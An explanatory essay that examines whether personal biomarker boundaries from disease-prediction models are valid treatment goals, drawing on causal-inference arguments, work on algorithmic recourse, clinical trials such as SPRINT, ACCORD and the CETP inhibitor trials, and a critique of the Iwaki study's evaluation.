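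In the marker example, suppose again that the model includes the hidden process. Pearl's formula averages the prediction at a low value over everyone, 20% of whom have the process, and gives the correct 14%. Averaging only over people who already have a low value, 6% of whom have the process, gives 7.6%. Conditioning on a low value brings back the error even though the model has all the information it needs.

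In the waist example, conditioning works in one direction and fails in the other. Suppose people whose waist is 5 cm smaller have glucose that is 4 mg/dL lower on average, entirely because of the waist. Suppose also that people whose glucose is 4 mg/dL lower have a waist that is 2 cm smaller on average. Then the drop in risk, in percentage points, is:

| Change | Real effect | Other input held fixed | Other input taken from similar people |
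|---|---|---|---|
| **Waist down 5 cm** | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| **Glucose down 4 mg/dL** | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Reducing waist size lowers glucose, so the estimated effect of a smaller waist should include the fall in glucose. Lowering glucose doesn't reduce waist size, but the last column includes a 2 cm reduction anyway, which adds a point to the benefit. Searching for similar records can't prevent this error, because the distance between two records doesn't show which measurement affects which.

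The same thing happened in the worked diagram for the patient with a blood sugar of 115. Lowering it to 110 was enough only because the second step also reduced the patient's waist size.

The actual algorithm also looks for records that resemble the patient in other ways, so it moves the other inputs only part of the way towards the average for people with the new value. The resulting record is more realistic, but it can still be wrong for a patient who has just changed one measurement.

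### Reversing the prediction and reversing the disease

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem with models used to decide who gets a loan or a job interview. They call advice on how to get a better decision next time "recourse". *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) notes that recourse now comes almost exclusively from counterfactual explanations.

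König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish two results of following advice to change a model's inputs. Acceptance means the model's prediction becomes favourable, and improvement means the real state it predicts becomes favourable. For a model that predicts disease onset, acceptance is a prediction of no onset, and improvement is staying free of the disease.

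In one simulation, a hospital admits visitors only if a model predicts that they don't have Covid. 91% of vaccinated people and 9% of unvaccinated people are free of Covid, and symptoms match infection 95% of the time. The model admits everyone without symptoms, vaccinated or not. Rejected visitors can get in most easily by suppressing their symptoms, for instance with cough drops, which reverses the prediction without changing the infection. Among rejected visitors who do this, the model's accuracy drops from about 95% to about 5%.

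Unlike cough drops, vaccination would lower the risk of infection, but it takes more effort, so a search for the easiest change doesn't return it.

### The best case for a boundary

König and colleagues also prove a result that supports using a model's predictions to set goals, under strict assumptions. Their Proposition 3 is

E[h*(x after the action) | x_G, do(a)] = P(good outcome after the action | x_G, do(a)).

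Here a is the action, and h* is the best possible model's probability of a good outcome, which for an onset model is one minus the predicted risk. x_G stands for the person's values on everything that the action cannot affect. The equation means that if everyone who shares these values takes the action, their average score afterwards equals the share who have a good outcome. It requires that:

- the action changes only causes of the outcome;
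- there is no hidden confounding;
- the new records are of a kind that occurs in the training data, which statisticians call positivity.

The proof relies on the fact that, under these assumptions, acting on a cause changes how many people have a given record but not how often people with that record have a good outcome. The model's probabilities therefore remain correct, and their average equals the share of people who have a good outcome. Acting on a marker changes how often people with a given record have a good outcome, as the cough drops did, so the probabilities are no longer correct. The model can still use markers as inputs, as long as the action changes them only through their causes.

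This is the best case for using a personal boundary as a goal. If blood sugar causes diabetes and the other assumptions hold, the 14% risk the model predicts at a blood sugar of 105 is also the average risk after an action that lowers blood sugar to 105. The predicted drop of 13 percentage points when blood sugar falls from 115 to 105 would then be a real effect. But the proposition is about the records people actually have after the action, so it applies to a point on a phase diagram only if the other 23 inputs have the values that the action would produce.

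A high probability of a good outcome can also come with only a small benefit. A person who reaches the diabetes boundary has an 87% chance of staying healthy, but if their predicted risk was 20% before, they already had an 80% chance, so the predicted gain is 7 percentage points.

### What happened in simulations

König and colleagues tested three kinds of advice on four simulated datasets, with 10 runs of 200 people each. They used simulations because they needed to know what would really happen to each person after each action. The first kind was ordinary counterfactual explanations. The second, causal recourse, accounts for how changing one input affects the others but still aims only to reverse the prediction. The third, their own method, looks for the easiest action that makes a good outcome likely enough. They set the required probability between 75% and 95%.

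| Simulated data | Inputs that are not causes | Prediction reversed, first two methods | Good outcome, first two methods | Good outcome, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three causes** | None | 86–100% | 41–49% | 75–95% |
| **Two causes and one effect** | One | 91–100% | 17–25% | 69–96% |
| **Programming skill** | Activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site | 100% | 0% | 93–98% |
| **Covid** | Symptoms | 92–100% | 0–1% | 61–95% |

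The first two methods nearly always reversed the prediction, but they had almost no effect on the real outcome in the programming and Covid data. For example, they recommended that people add more code to their GitHub profile to be classed as skilled programmers. The new method recommended a degree or more work experience, which takes more effort but makes them better programmers. Causal recourse did about as badly as counterfactual explanations, so one has to know which inputs affect the outcome as well as how the inputs affect each other.

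When all the inputs were causes, nearly half of the people had a good outcome, which is about what Proposition 3 implies. The first two methods search for the easiest change that crosses the 50% threshold, so people tend to end up just past it.

Changes that stop just past the threshold also often fail when the model is retrained. When the researchers trained new models on the same data with three causes, the changes from the first two methods reversed the new models' predictions 60–72% of the time, compared with 90–99% for the new method.

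The new method had a big advantage, though, because König and colleagues gave it correct causal information about each dataset. They acknowledge that such information is rarely available in practice, but write that "guiding action without causal knowledge is impossible".

### When people follow the advice

Advice can also change the data that later models learn from. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies whether recommendations still work after many people have followed them and the model has been refitted.

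In the marker example, people who reach the goal might still be predicted to fall ill if the model is refitted. Suppose a clinic uses a threshold of 10%, so the goal is a low value, which has a predicted risk of 7.6%. All 320 people with a high value take the drug and reach the goal. Now all 1,000 people have a low value, and 140 of them fall ill. A model fitted to these records would give a low value a risk of 14%, which is above the threshold. It would therefore predict onset for all 1,000 people, including the 680 who had a low value all along.

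The 2025 paper shows that, without hidden confounding, refitting can make advice invalid in only two ways. The advice may change effects of the outcome instead of its causes, or effects of the outcome may influence who gets which advice.

The researchers tested the first problem on college admissions data, where the aim was to predict students' first-year grades. They assumed a causal model and made an effect of the grades easier to change than a cause. After they refitted the prediction model on a mixture of old and new data, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse, but did not change for people who had followed the improvement-focused method.

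The second problem can arise even when the advice is to change a real cause. In one example, a company wants to hire qualified programmers. Having a degree makes people more likely to be qualified, and so does a hidden trait, the ability to work independently. Of the applicants who already have a degree, 55% are qualified. The model rejects only people with neither a degree nor much GitHub activity, all of whom have less of the hidden trait. If they then get a degree, only 18% of them are qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, a refitted model rejects every applicant with a degree.

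This example has no hidden confounding, and the degree does help. Proposition 3 also holds, because 55% would be qualified if everybody got a degree. But only rejected applicants receive the advice, and their results are worse than the average.

Prevention goals have the same difficulty because they are for people who are predicted to develop a disease. These people may have more of its hidden causes than others do, and those causes remain after they reach the goal. The researchers show that advice to change the causes of an outcome stays valid if the hidden influences take new values after the action, as a person's mood might from one day to the next. A patient's genes stay the same, so a patient who lowers their blood sugar to 105 may still have a higher risk than someone whose blood sugar was always 105.

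## Why it matters how a biomarker target is reached

A patient with a blood sugar of 115 could reach the goal of "below 110" in several ways. They could lose weight, exercise more or take metformin, a common diabetes drug. An illness that reduces their appetite could also lower the reading. If blood sugar is a model's only input, the predicted risk at 105 is the same in every case. The real risk may differ, because each of these also affects the body in other ways.

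### The argument over obesity

Epidemiologists have debated this problem mainly in connection with body weight. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, criticised studies that estimate the effect of obesity on mortality from records of people with different BMIs. Such studies rely on an assumption called consistency. With Y(x) as a person's potential outcome at a BMI of x, consistency means that

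Y = Y(x) for everyone whose BMI is in fact x.

Hernán and Taubman argue that the studies violate this assumption. The studies don't specify how anyone's BMI would change, and different methods could lead to different mortality even if the same person ended up with the same BMI. In that case Y(x) has no single value. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* lists exercise, diet, depression, cancer and amputation among the ways a person can lose weight.

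Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, disagree with this argument but use made-up figures to show what it implies. If the argument were right, nobody could say that obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year, only that exercise would prevent 100,000 deaths among obese people, diet 50,000, the two together 120,000, and liposuction none.

The same objection applies to a blood sugar of 105. VanderWeele (2018), in *eAppendix for “On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, describes one way to interpret an estimate when people have reached a value by different routes. Under certain assumptions, it is a weighted average:

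risk at 105 = Σ P(route k | X = 105) × (risk if route k leads to 105), summed over all routes k.

Suppose people like the patient have a 10% risk of diabetes if they get to 105 by losing weight, and an 18% risk if they get there with a drug. In one clinic's records, three quarters of those who reached 105 lost weight and a quarter took the drug, so their average risk is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 18% = 12%. In a clinic where the proportions are reversed, it is 16%. Neither average is right for a patient who has chosen one route. Two models trained in these clinics could also put the boundary in different places, even though the patients respond in the same way. VanderWeele adds that it is hard to judge whether the assumptions behind the average hold if nobody recorded the routes.

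According to VanderWeele, an intervention can be more or less well defined. Its description must be exact enough to determine each person's outcome, and how exact that is depends on the outcome in question. If a pill has the same effect in the morning and the evening, "take the pill" is exact enough. A change in blood sugar is more like a change in a town's temperature from 40 degrees to 30, which is much vaguer because the wind and air pressure would have to be different too, and they could have effects of their own.

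### In defence of biomarker targets

In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) replies that obesity can have an effect of its own, whatever produced it. He treats do(X=x) as an imaginary minimal change that leaves everything alone except X and the processes that respond to it. He counts the side effects of diet and exercise as effects of those interventions, not of obesity. He compares obesity to the air pressure in a tyre. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of air, but it still makes sense to ask how pressure affects the ride. He argues that by Hernán and Taubman's standard, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ.

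An effect defined this way can be useful even if nobody can produce the minimal change. Pearl imagines a salesman with a drug that reduces obesity. A customer who knows that obesity affects nothing they care about can turn the drug down without asking how it works. Similarly, a patient can dismiss a target for a biomarker that predicts disease but doesn't cause it.

Even if a biomarker does affect the disease, a patient also needs to know what else the treatment used to change it does. Pearl accepts that real interventions have side effects and suggests a separate operator for them, do_a(X=x), where a is the means of getting X to x. The patient at 115 has to choose between actual treatments, so the effect of do_a(X=x) is what matters to them. It includes the effect of lower blood sugar and everything else the diet or drug does.

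Vandenbroucke and colleagues object that an intervention can always be specified more exactly. "Exercise" could mean running or boxing, and running could mean sprints of 100 or 200 metres. They also point out that the method sometimes makes little difference. High blood pressure can start in the kidneys, heart or blood vessels, and drugs lower it by several mechanisms, but lowering it is generally beneficial whatever the cause or drug.

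This is a good argument for blood pressure targets, but it rests on what happened when people took the drugs, so it can't be extended to other biomarkers without similar evidence. *The potential impact fraction of population weight reduction scenarios on non-communicable diseases* estimates how much disease could be prevented by weight loss in Belgium. To do this, it had to assume that every way of reducing BMI has the same effect, which it acknowledges is unlikely.

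### When people in the training data are already on treatment

The people whose records train an onset model also reached their readings in different ways, some by taking a drug. Van Geloven and colleagues describe three common methods of handling this, all of which can mislead someone who uses the model to choose a treatment.

One way to handle treatment in a prediction model is to include it as an input, as the New Zealand model PREDICT does. In that model, confounding makes blood-pressure drugs appear to raise cardiovascular risk. A paper published in 2025 gives the example of a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes these drugs and has a systolic pressure of 120. Her predicted risk is 15%, but it falls to 11% if the entry for the drugs is changed to "no".

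Another approach is to exclude everyone who takes the drugs. Van Geloven and colleagues explain that a version of PREDICT built this way would again give the woman a risk of about 11%. It would be based on relatively healthy people, many of whom have a pressure of 120 without medication, whereas hers is 120 on medication and could rise if she stopped. Including only treated people causes the opposite problem. A review of models for patients on a heart-lung machine found 58 studies, all limited to patients who had received this treatment. The stated main purpose of 11 of them was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

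The remaining option is to ignore treatment. The model then predicts risk "under current care", which assumes that people are treated as they were when the data were collected. QRISK3, for example, does not account for the fact that some people in its data started taking statins later. A person's predicted risk may therefore be low because similar people went on to take the drug that the doctor is now thinking of withholding.

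An invented example shows what this does to a boundary. Suppose a drug lowers systolic blood pressure from 145 to 125, and 1,200 people have these readings and risks:

| | People | People who fall ill | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **125 without the drug** | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| **125 with the drug, 145 before** | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| **145 without the drug** | 200 | 30 | 15% |

Suppose also that the 400 people who started at 145 were alike in every other way. The drug then lowers their risk from 15% to 10%, a benefit of five percentage points. The remaining difference from people who were always at 125 could be due to years of damage to their arteries. A model would give these estimates for a person who is now at 145:

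| How the model handles the drug | Risk at 145 | Risk at 125 | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignores it** | 15% | 6% | 9 points |
| **Leaves out people who take it** | 15% | 5% | 10 points |
| **Includes it, entry stays at "no"** | 15% | 5% | 10 points |
| **Includes it, entry changes to "yes"** | 15% | 10% | 5 points |

With a threshold of 8%, a pressure of 125 is on the non-onset side of the boundary in the first three rows. But someone who reaches 125 with the drug still has a risk of 10%, which is above the threshold. The last row is correct, but only because the example, unlike the PREDICT data, has no confounding.

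The Iwaki data also include people taking medicine for high blood pressure, who made up 15.9% of the men and 16.0% of the women at their first checkup. These were 293 people, so Nakamura and colleagues must have calculated the percentages from about 1,800 participants, not all 3,238. Their definition of hypertension includes anyone on such medicine, so their model of hypertension onset leaves out everyone already taking it. Their definition of chronic kidney disease depends only on kidney function, so the model for that disease could include people whose blood pressure was low because of a drug.

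Because the definition of hypertension includes being on treatment, a participant can reach a blood pressure goal and still be counted as having developed the disease. Suppose two participants lower their systolic pressure from 138 to 125, one by losing weight and the other with a drug. Only the one taking the drug would be counted as having developed hypertension. The definition of diabetes also includes being on treatment, so the same problem arises there.

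To avoid such misunderstandings, van Geloven and colleagues want developers to state the treatment conditions under which a model's predictions hold. The developers of a phase diagram would need to state whether its risk at 110 is for people who reached 110 by taking a drug, people who reached it by losing weight or people who have always been there. In an earlier version of the paper, van Geloven and colleagues also warn that methods for explaining machine-learning models are just as easy to misread.

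### Two ways to lower blood sugar

A trial can directly test a way of reaching a biomarker target. The Diabetes Prevention Program, a US trial, compared two ways of preventing type 2 diabetes in 3,234 people who had raised blood sugar and were overweight on average. To take part, most people needed a fasting blood sugar of 95 to 125 mg/dL and a raised reading two hours after a sugary drink, so the patient at 115 could have qualified.

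The researchers randomly assigned the participants to a lifestyle programme, metformin or a placebo. The lifestyle programme had no blood sugar target. Its goals were to lose at least 7% of body weight and to do at least 150 minutes of physical activity a week, and each participant had a course of 16 lessons on how to do this. As the Diabetes Prevention Program Research Group (2002) reported in *Reduction in the Incidence of Type 2 Diabetes with Lifestyle Intervention or Metformin*, the average follow-up was 2.8 years:

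| Group | Average weight loss | Diabetes cases per 100 people per year | Reduction compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lifestyle** | 5.6 kg | 4.8 | 58% |
| **Metformin** | 2.1 kg | 7.8 | 31% |
| **Placebo** | 0.1 kg | 11.0 | – |

In the first year, fasting blood sugar fell by similar amounts in the lifestyle and metformin groups, but the lifestyle programme prevented many more cases of diabetes. One likely reason is that it was better at restoring normal blood sugar after the sugary drink. A target for fasting blood sugar alone would have made the two treatments look about equally good.

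The lifestyle result is for the whole group, including people who didn't reach the goals. Half had lost 7% of their weight after 24 weeks, and only 38% had done so at their latest visit. The trial therefore measured the effect of receiving this programme, which could differ from the effect of losing 7%.

Metformin lowers blood sugar, the measurement that defines diabetes. Some people in the metformin group might therefore have had the same underlying disease as before, with the drug keeping their readings just below the diagnostic limit.

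The research group tested this in *Effects of Withdrawal From Metformin on the Development of Diabetes in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (2003). Participants who had not developed diabetes stopped taking metformin or the placebo for one to two weeks, then had another glucose test. Before the break, the odds of having been diagnosed were 34% lower in the metformin group than in the placebo group (odds ratio 0.66). During the break, new diagnoses were more common among people who had been on metformin (odds ratio 1.49, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 2.38), although chance could explain this difference.

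When the researchers counted the diagnoses from both periods, the reduction in odds with metformin shrank from 34% to 25%, so about a quarter of the apparent prevention disappeared within two weeks of stopping the drug. The rest lasted through the break, but one or two weeks is too short to show whether it would have lasted for years.

For the patient at 115, a reading below the boundary is therefore an ambiguous measure of success. If the patient takes metformin, a reading of 105 may partly reflect the drug's effect that day. The withdrawal study did not include the lifestyle group, so it doesn't show how much of their benefit would remain if they went back to their old habits.

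### Targets that helped and a target that harmed

Some trials have randomly assigned people to numerical targets. SPRINT compared systolic blood pressure targets of under 120 and under 140 in 9,361 Americans who had a high risk of cardiovascular disease but no diabetes (SPRINT Research Group, 2015, *A Randomized Trial of Intensive versus Standard Blood-Pressure Control*). An earlier trial, part of the larger ACCORD study, had compared the same targets in 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes and found no clear reduction in its main outcome. BPROAD tested them again in 12,821 people with type 2 diabetes in China (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Intensive Blood-Pressure Control in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*).

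ACCORD also tested a target for blood sugar in 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes, a high cardiovascular risk and a median HbA1c of 8.1%. The researchers assigned half to an HbA1c target below 6.0%, the normal range, and half to a target of 7.0% to 7.9%. The ACCORD Study Group (2008) reported the outcome in *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes*.

The main outcome in all three trials combined heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. SPRINT and BPROAD also counted heart failure, and SPRINT counted other acute heart problems.

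| Trial | Targets | Typical reading after one year | Main outcome, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SPRINT** | Under 120 or under 140 | 121 or 136 | 1.65% or 2.19% |
| **BPROAD** | Under 120 or under 140 | 122 or 133 | 1.65% or 2.09% |
| **ACCORD, blood sugar** | HbA1c under 6.0% or 7.0–7.9% | 6.4% or 7.5% | 2.11% or 2.29% |

The lower blood pressure target reduced the rate of the main outcome by 25% in SPRINT and 21% in BPROAD, and reduced deaths from any cause by 27% in SPRINT. Its harms included more cases of dangerously low blood pressure and, in SPRINT, of acute kidney injury. These results support Vandenbroucke and colleagues' view that it can be sensible to set a target for blood pressure. But the trials tested a target together with a way of reaching it. Doctors in SPRINT followed a treatment protocol and prescribed an average of 2.8 blood-pressure drugs in the group with the lower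 target and 1.8 in the other. In both trials, the average reading in the group aiming for less than 120 was slightly above 120, so the benefit came from aiming for the target, whether or not people reached it.

In ACCORD, the lower blood sugar target did not clearly reduce the main outcome, and 257 people died in the group with that target compared with 203 in the other, a 22% higher death rate. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of 3.5 years. To get HbA1c so low, doctors used more drugs and more insulin. About 10.5% of people with the lower target needed medical help for low blood sugar, compared with 3.5% of the others, and twice as many gained more than 10 kg. Nobody has established which part of the treatment caused the extra deaths.

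In a later analysis of the same trial, *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010) looked at the HbA1c levels that participants actually reached. Among people given the lower target, those with a lower average HbA1c were less likely to die. The excess deaths compared with the group with the higher target occurred among people whose average stayed above 7%. Giving people the lower target increased deaths overall, even though those who got close to it did better than those who didn't.

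Someone with only the records of the lower-target group might have concluded that the target saved lives. The people who failed to lower their HbA1c may have been sicker to begin with or had more trouble following the treatment. The harm was visible only because researchers had randomly assigned other participants to a different target.

### Raising HDL cholesterol

HDL cholesterol predicts heart disease but turned out to be a poor target. People with higher HDL have fewer heart attacks, so a model can use HDL to predict risk, and a phase diagram could easily give someone a goal of raising it. Drug companies developed drugs that raise HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles.

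Three large trials compared drugs of this type with a placebo. Schwartz, Olsson and colleagues (2012) tested dalcetrapib in people who had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency (*Effects of Dalcetrapib in Patients with a Recent Acute Coronary Syndrome*). Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) tested torcetrapib in people at high cardiovascular risk (*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*). The REVEAL Collaborative Group (2017) tested anacetrapib in people with diseased arteries who were already taking a statin (*Effects of Anacetrapib in Patients with Atherosclerotic Vascular Disease*).

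| Drug | People in the trial | Rise in HDL | Other changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dalcetrapib** | 15,871 | 31–40% (placebo 4–11%) | Almost none in LDL | No benefit: 8.3% had a cardiovascular event, against 8.0% on placebo |
| **Torcetrapib** | 15,067 | 72% | LDL down 25%, systolic pressure up 5.4 | 25% more cardiovascular events, 58% more deaths |
| **Anacetrapib** | 30,449 | 104% | Non-HDL cholesterol down 18% | 9% fewer major coronary events |

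All three drugs raised HDL, but dalcetrapib didn't prevent heart disease, torcetrapib did harm and anacetrapib helped. Dalcetrapib is the nearest to Pearl's imaginary minimal change because it did little except raise HDL. Torcetrapib improved both HDL and LDL, so a risk model based on cholesterol would have predicted a benefit. It also raised blood pressure, which may explain part of the harm, but probably not all of it. The REVEAL researchers thought that anacetrapib worked by reducing non-HDL cholesterol, which includes LDL, so its benefit is weak evidence for an HDL target.

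Genetic studies can test a biomarker without relying on a drug. Mendelian randomisation, the method that found no causal effect of urate on kidney disease, uses the fact that parents pass on one of their two copies of each gene at random. A gene variant that raises HDL therefore divides people into groups with higher and lower HDL, much as a trial would. If HDL protects the heart, people with the variant should have fewer heart attacks. This reasoning assumes that:

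- the variant really does raise HDL;
- nothing else, such as ancestry, makes both the variant and heart attacks more common in the same people;
- the variant affects heart attacks only through HDL.

*Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) reports on a genetic variant that about 2.6% of people carry. Carriers' HDL levels were about 0.14 mmol/L (5 mg/dL) higher than other people's, but their other blood fats were similar. Based on the usual association between HDL and heart attacks, carriers should have had a 13% lower risk. The researchers compared 20,913 people who had had a heart attack with 95,407 who had not. The odds ratio for carriers was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11), so there was no sign of the expected benefit.

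Together, 14 variants that affect HDL also showed no clear effect on the odds of a heart attack. In the same analysis of variants that affect LDL, a genetic increase in LDL of one standard deviation roughly doubled those odds, so the method could detect a cause when there was one. Genetic differences last a lifetime, so they can't show exactly what a drug would do in a few years. But the genetic results and the dalcetrapib trial agree despite having different weaknesses, so raising HDL by itself is unlikely to prevent heart attacks.

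### Being offered help to reach a target

Health services can't set anyone's waist or blood sugar to a chosen value. They can offer advice, which people may or may not follow. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* illustrates this distinction with a programme to encourage breastfeeding. Being offered the programme, taking part in it and breastfeeding are three different treatments, and each can have a different effect on the baby's weight.

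In 2008, Japan's health ministry began a national system of yearly checkups and health guidance for people aged 40 to 74, about 52 million people according to *Low fasting plasma glucose level as a predictor of new-onset diabetes mellitus*. Men qualify for guidance if they have a waist of at least 85 cm and at least one other cardiovascular risk factor, such as high blood pressure. The guidance consists of advice on a healthy lifestyle and, where necessary, on seeing a doctor.

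Fukuma, Iizuka and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of this system in *Association of the National Health Guidance Intervention for Obesity and Cardiovascular Risks With Health Outcomes Among Japanese Men*, using the waist threshold in a regression discontinuity design. Men with a waist of 84.9 cm should be almost the same as men with a waist of 85.1 cm, except that only the second group can qualify because of their waist. If the men's later weight, plotted against their original waist, jumps suddenly at 85 cm, the offer of guidance probably caused it. Comparing all the men who qualified with all those who didn't would be misleading, because the men who qualified had larger waists and were less healthy to begin with.

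The study's result is valid only if nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. This condition would not hold if, for example, staff often recorded a waist of 85.1 cm as 84.9 cm to spare certain men the guidance. The result also applies only to men near the threshold. Men with much larger waists might gain more from the advice.

The study covered 74,693 men who had checkups between 2013 and 2018. A year after their checkup, men just above the threshold weighed 0.29 kg less than they would have without the offer, and their waists were 0.34 cm smaller. The weight difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant after three to four years. The researchers found no evidence of any effect on blood pressure, HbA1c or LDL cholesterol in any of the four years.

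These figures measure the effect of being offered guidance. Many eligible men don't take part, which dilutes the average effect. If one man in five took part and the offer had no effect on the rest, a difference of 0.29 kg would mean that the guidance helped participants lose about 5 × 0.29 = 1.45 kg. That would still be much less than the 5.6 kg that people in the American lifestyle programme lost with 16 individual lessons and continuing support.

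The study can't show what happens to a man whose waist shrinks from 86 cm to 84 cm. He might benefit a lot or very little, and that could depend on how he lost the 2 cm. Even if reaching a personal boundary prevented disease, a clinic that told patients their boundaries would help them only if knowing led them to change something.

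## How predicted cases that did and did not develop disease are compared

Nakamura and colleagues drew personal boundaries for participants in the Iwaki project after the checkups, so nobody had been given one to aim for. But participants' measurements changed between checkups, and some crossed these boundaries. The researchers used these changes to test the boundaries as goals. They hypothesized that people could avoid a predicted disease if their measurements improved beyond their personal boundaries.

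### The steps of the comparison

The comparison used only the test data and had the same steps for each disease:

1. Take every predicted-onset record, which is a checkup at which the person did not have the disease but the model's risk was at or above the threshold.
2. Split these records into true and false positives, depending on whether the person met the definition of the disease within three years.
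3. Draw the record's phase diagrams, one for each pair of inputs.
4. Plot the person's later values of the two axis variables on each of these diagrams.
5. Count a diagram as improved if at least one later point lies on the non-onset side.
6. Drop the diagrams that have no boundary, and work out what share of the rest improved. The researchers call this share the "improved HDPD proportion".
7. Compare the shares of the two groups with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the records by their share and checks whether one group tends to rank higher.

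In the worked example, the invented model has three inputs (blood sugar, triglycerides and waist), so there are three diagrams, one for each pair of inputs. Suppose the patient's blood sugar is 116, 109 and 118 at the next three checkups, and the other two measurements stay the same. The reading of 109 is on the non-onset side in both diagrams that include blood sugar, so both count as improved, even though the last reading is higher than the first. The diagram for triglycerides and waist has a boundary, but the patient never crosses it. The share of diagrams that count as improved is two out of three, or 67%.

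A real record could have up to 300 diagrams, but the researchers skipped any pair of inputs for which the person's reading was missing. The diabetes test records averaged about 268 diagrams each.

### The result

The share of improved diagrams was significantly higher among the false positives for seven of the 11 diseases. For the other four, the difference went the same way but was not significant. The number of records varied a lot:

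| Disease | True positives | False positives | What defines the disease | Most important input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arteriosclerosis** | 66 | 122 | Pulse wave speed, a sign of stiff arteries | Pulse wave speed |
| **Chronic kidney disease** | 19 | 84 | eGFR | eGFR |
| **Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease** | 16 | 58 | Share of a full breath exhaled in the first second | The same share |
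| **Dementia** | 2 | 3 | Score on a memory and thinking test, or medication | The same score |
| **Diabetes** | 24 | 38 | HbA1c, blood sugar or treatment | HbA1c |
| **Abnormal blood fats** | 54 | 98 | LDL, HDL, triglycerides or medication | LDL |
| **Hypertension** | 101 | 139 | Systolic or diastolic pressure, or medication | Mean arterial pressure |
| **Knee osteoarthritis** | 54 | 91 | Grade on an X-ray | Ferritin, a protein that stores iron |
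| **Locomotive syndrome** | 25 | 137 | Answers to 25 questions | A leg score |
| **Obesity** | 28 | 62 | BMI | BMI |
| **Low bone density** | 82 | 135 | Bone density score | The same score |

Nakamura and colleagues do not name the seven diseases in their text, but dementia can't be one of them because it had only two true positives and three false positives. Two true positives can be ranked among five records in only ten ways, so even if both had ranked below all the false positives, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.2. The researchers suggest that the small number of dementia cases may partly explain the lack of significance. They show the shares as box plots and don't state the size of any difference.

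They conclude that "health improvements beyond personal boundaries can prevent disease onset". They therefore consider that the boundaries can be reasonable treatment goals, but call for prospective studies "to precisely demonstrate their clinical utility". The word "precisely" implies that the comparison has already shown roughly what those studies would show.

The comparison groups people by outcome and shows that those who stayed healthy had improved in more diagrams, but a patient would want to know how many of the people who improve fall ill. Suppose each diabetes record counted as either improved or not, and that 27 of the 38 false positives and 12 of the 24 true positives had improved. Then 12 of the 39 improved records (31%) would have been followed by diabetes, compared with 12 of the other 23 (52%). The reported results don't allow this calculation because each record has a share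 of improved diagrams, not a yes or no. The gap between 52% and 31% would be the effect of improving only if the improved and unimproved groups were otherwise alike.

### What the comparison has in its favour

Lenatti and colleagues judged their goals by how close those goals were to a patient's current values and whether clinicians agreed with them. Nakamura and colleagues at least checked their boundaries against what later happened to real people.

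These people were also new to the models, because nobody's records were in both the training and the test data. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) advise this separation in *PROBAST+AI*, a checklist for judging studies of medical prediction models. Overlap can make a model seem more accurate than it is.

For all 11 diseases, the false positives crossed the boundaries more often than the true positives did, as expected. If the boundaries had been mostly noise, the false positives would have crossed them no more often. If many boundaries had pointed the wrong way, as in the diagram where the goal was higher cholesterol, the result might have been reversed. Eleven coin tosses all come up heads only about once in 2,048 attempts. The diseases share participants and inputs, so they aren't as independent as coin tosses, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

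A person's later position relative to the boundary does seem to be related to whether they fall ill, but that would also be true of a boundary drawn on a marker that doesn't cause the disease. Suppose a model predicts lung cancer from stained fingers, and researchers follow the people it flags for long enough. Many of those whose stains fade will have given up smoking, so fewer of them will get lung cancer. The false positives would therefore have cleaner fingers than the true positives, and the same reasoning would make clean fingers an intervention goal.

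### When the same readings measure improvement and disease

For many of the diseases, we can learn little even from a link between crossing the boundary and staying healthy, because the same readings determine both. In eight of the 11 models, the most important input was a reading that helps define the disease. In the hypertension model, it was mean arterial pressure, which rises and falls with the systolic and diastolic pressures in the definition.

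Obesity is the simplest case. Suppose the model predicts obesity for somebody with a BMI of 24.6, and the personal boundary is at 24. If this person's BMI is below 24 at every later checkup, the diagram counts as improved, and the person can't be obese, because obesity means a BMI of 25 or more. This follows from the definition of obesity, so health records aren't needed to show it.

The overlap is less complete when the boundary is far below the diagnostic limit, but it can still create a difference where there is no protection at all. Suppose the patient's boundary for blood sugar is at 110. At each of the next three checkups, the reading is 105, 115 or 130, each with the same probability, and no reading affects the next one. A reading of 105 counts as improvement, and a reading of 130 counts as diabetes because it is above the limit of 126. There are 27 equally likely sequences of three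 readings:

| | Sequences | Sequences with at least one 105 |
|---|---|---|
| **No reading of 130 (false positive)** | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| **At least one reading of 130 (true positive)** | 19 | 12 (63%) |

In this example, a drop to 105 doesn't protect anybody, because the chance of a 130 at the next checkup is one in three whatever the last reading was. The false positives still improve more often than the true positives, because a checkup with a reading of 130 can't also have a reading of 105. With enough records, this difference would be highly significant in a rank-sum test.

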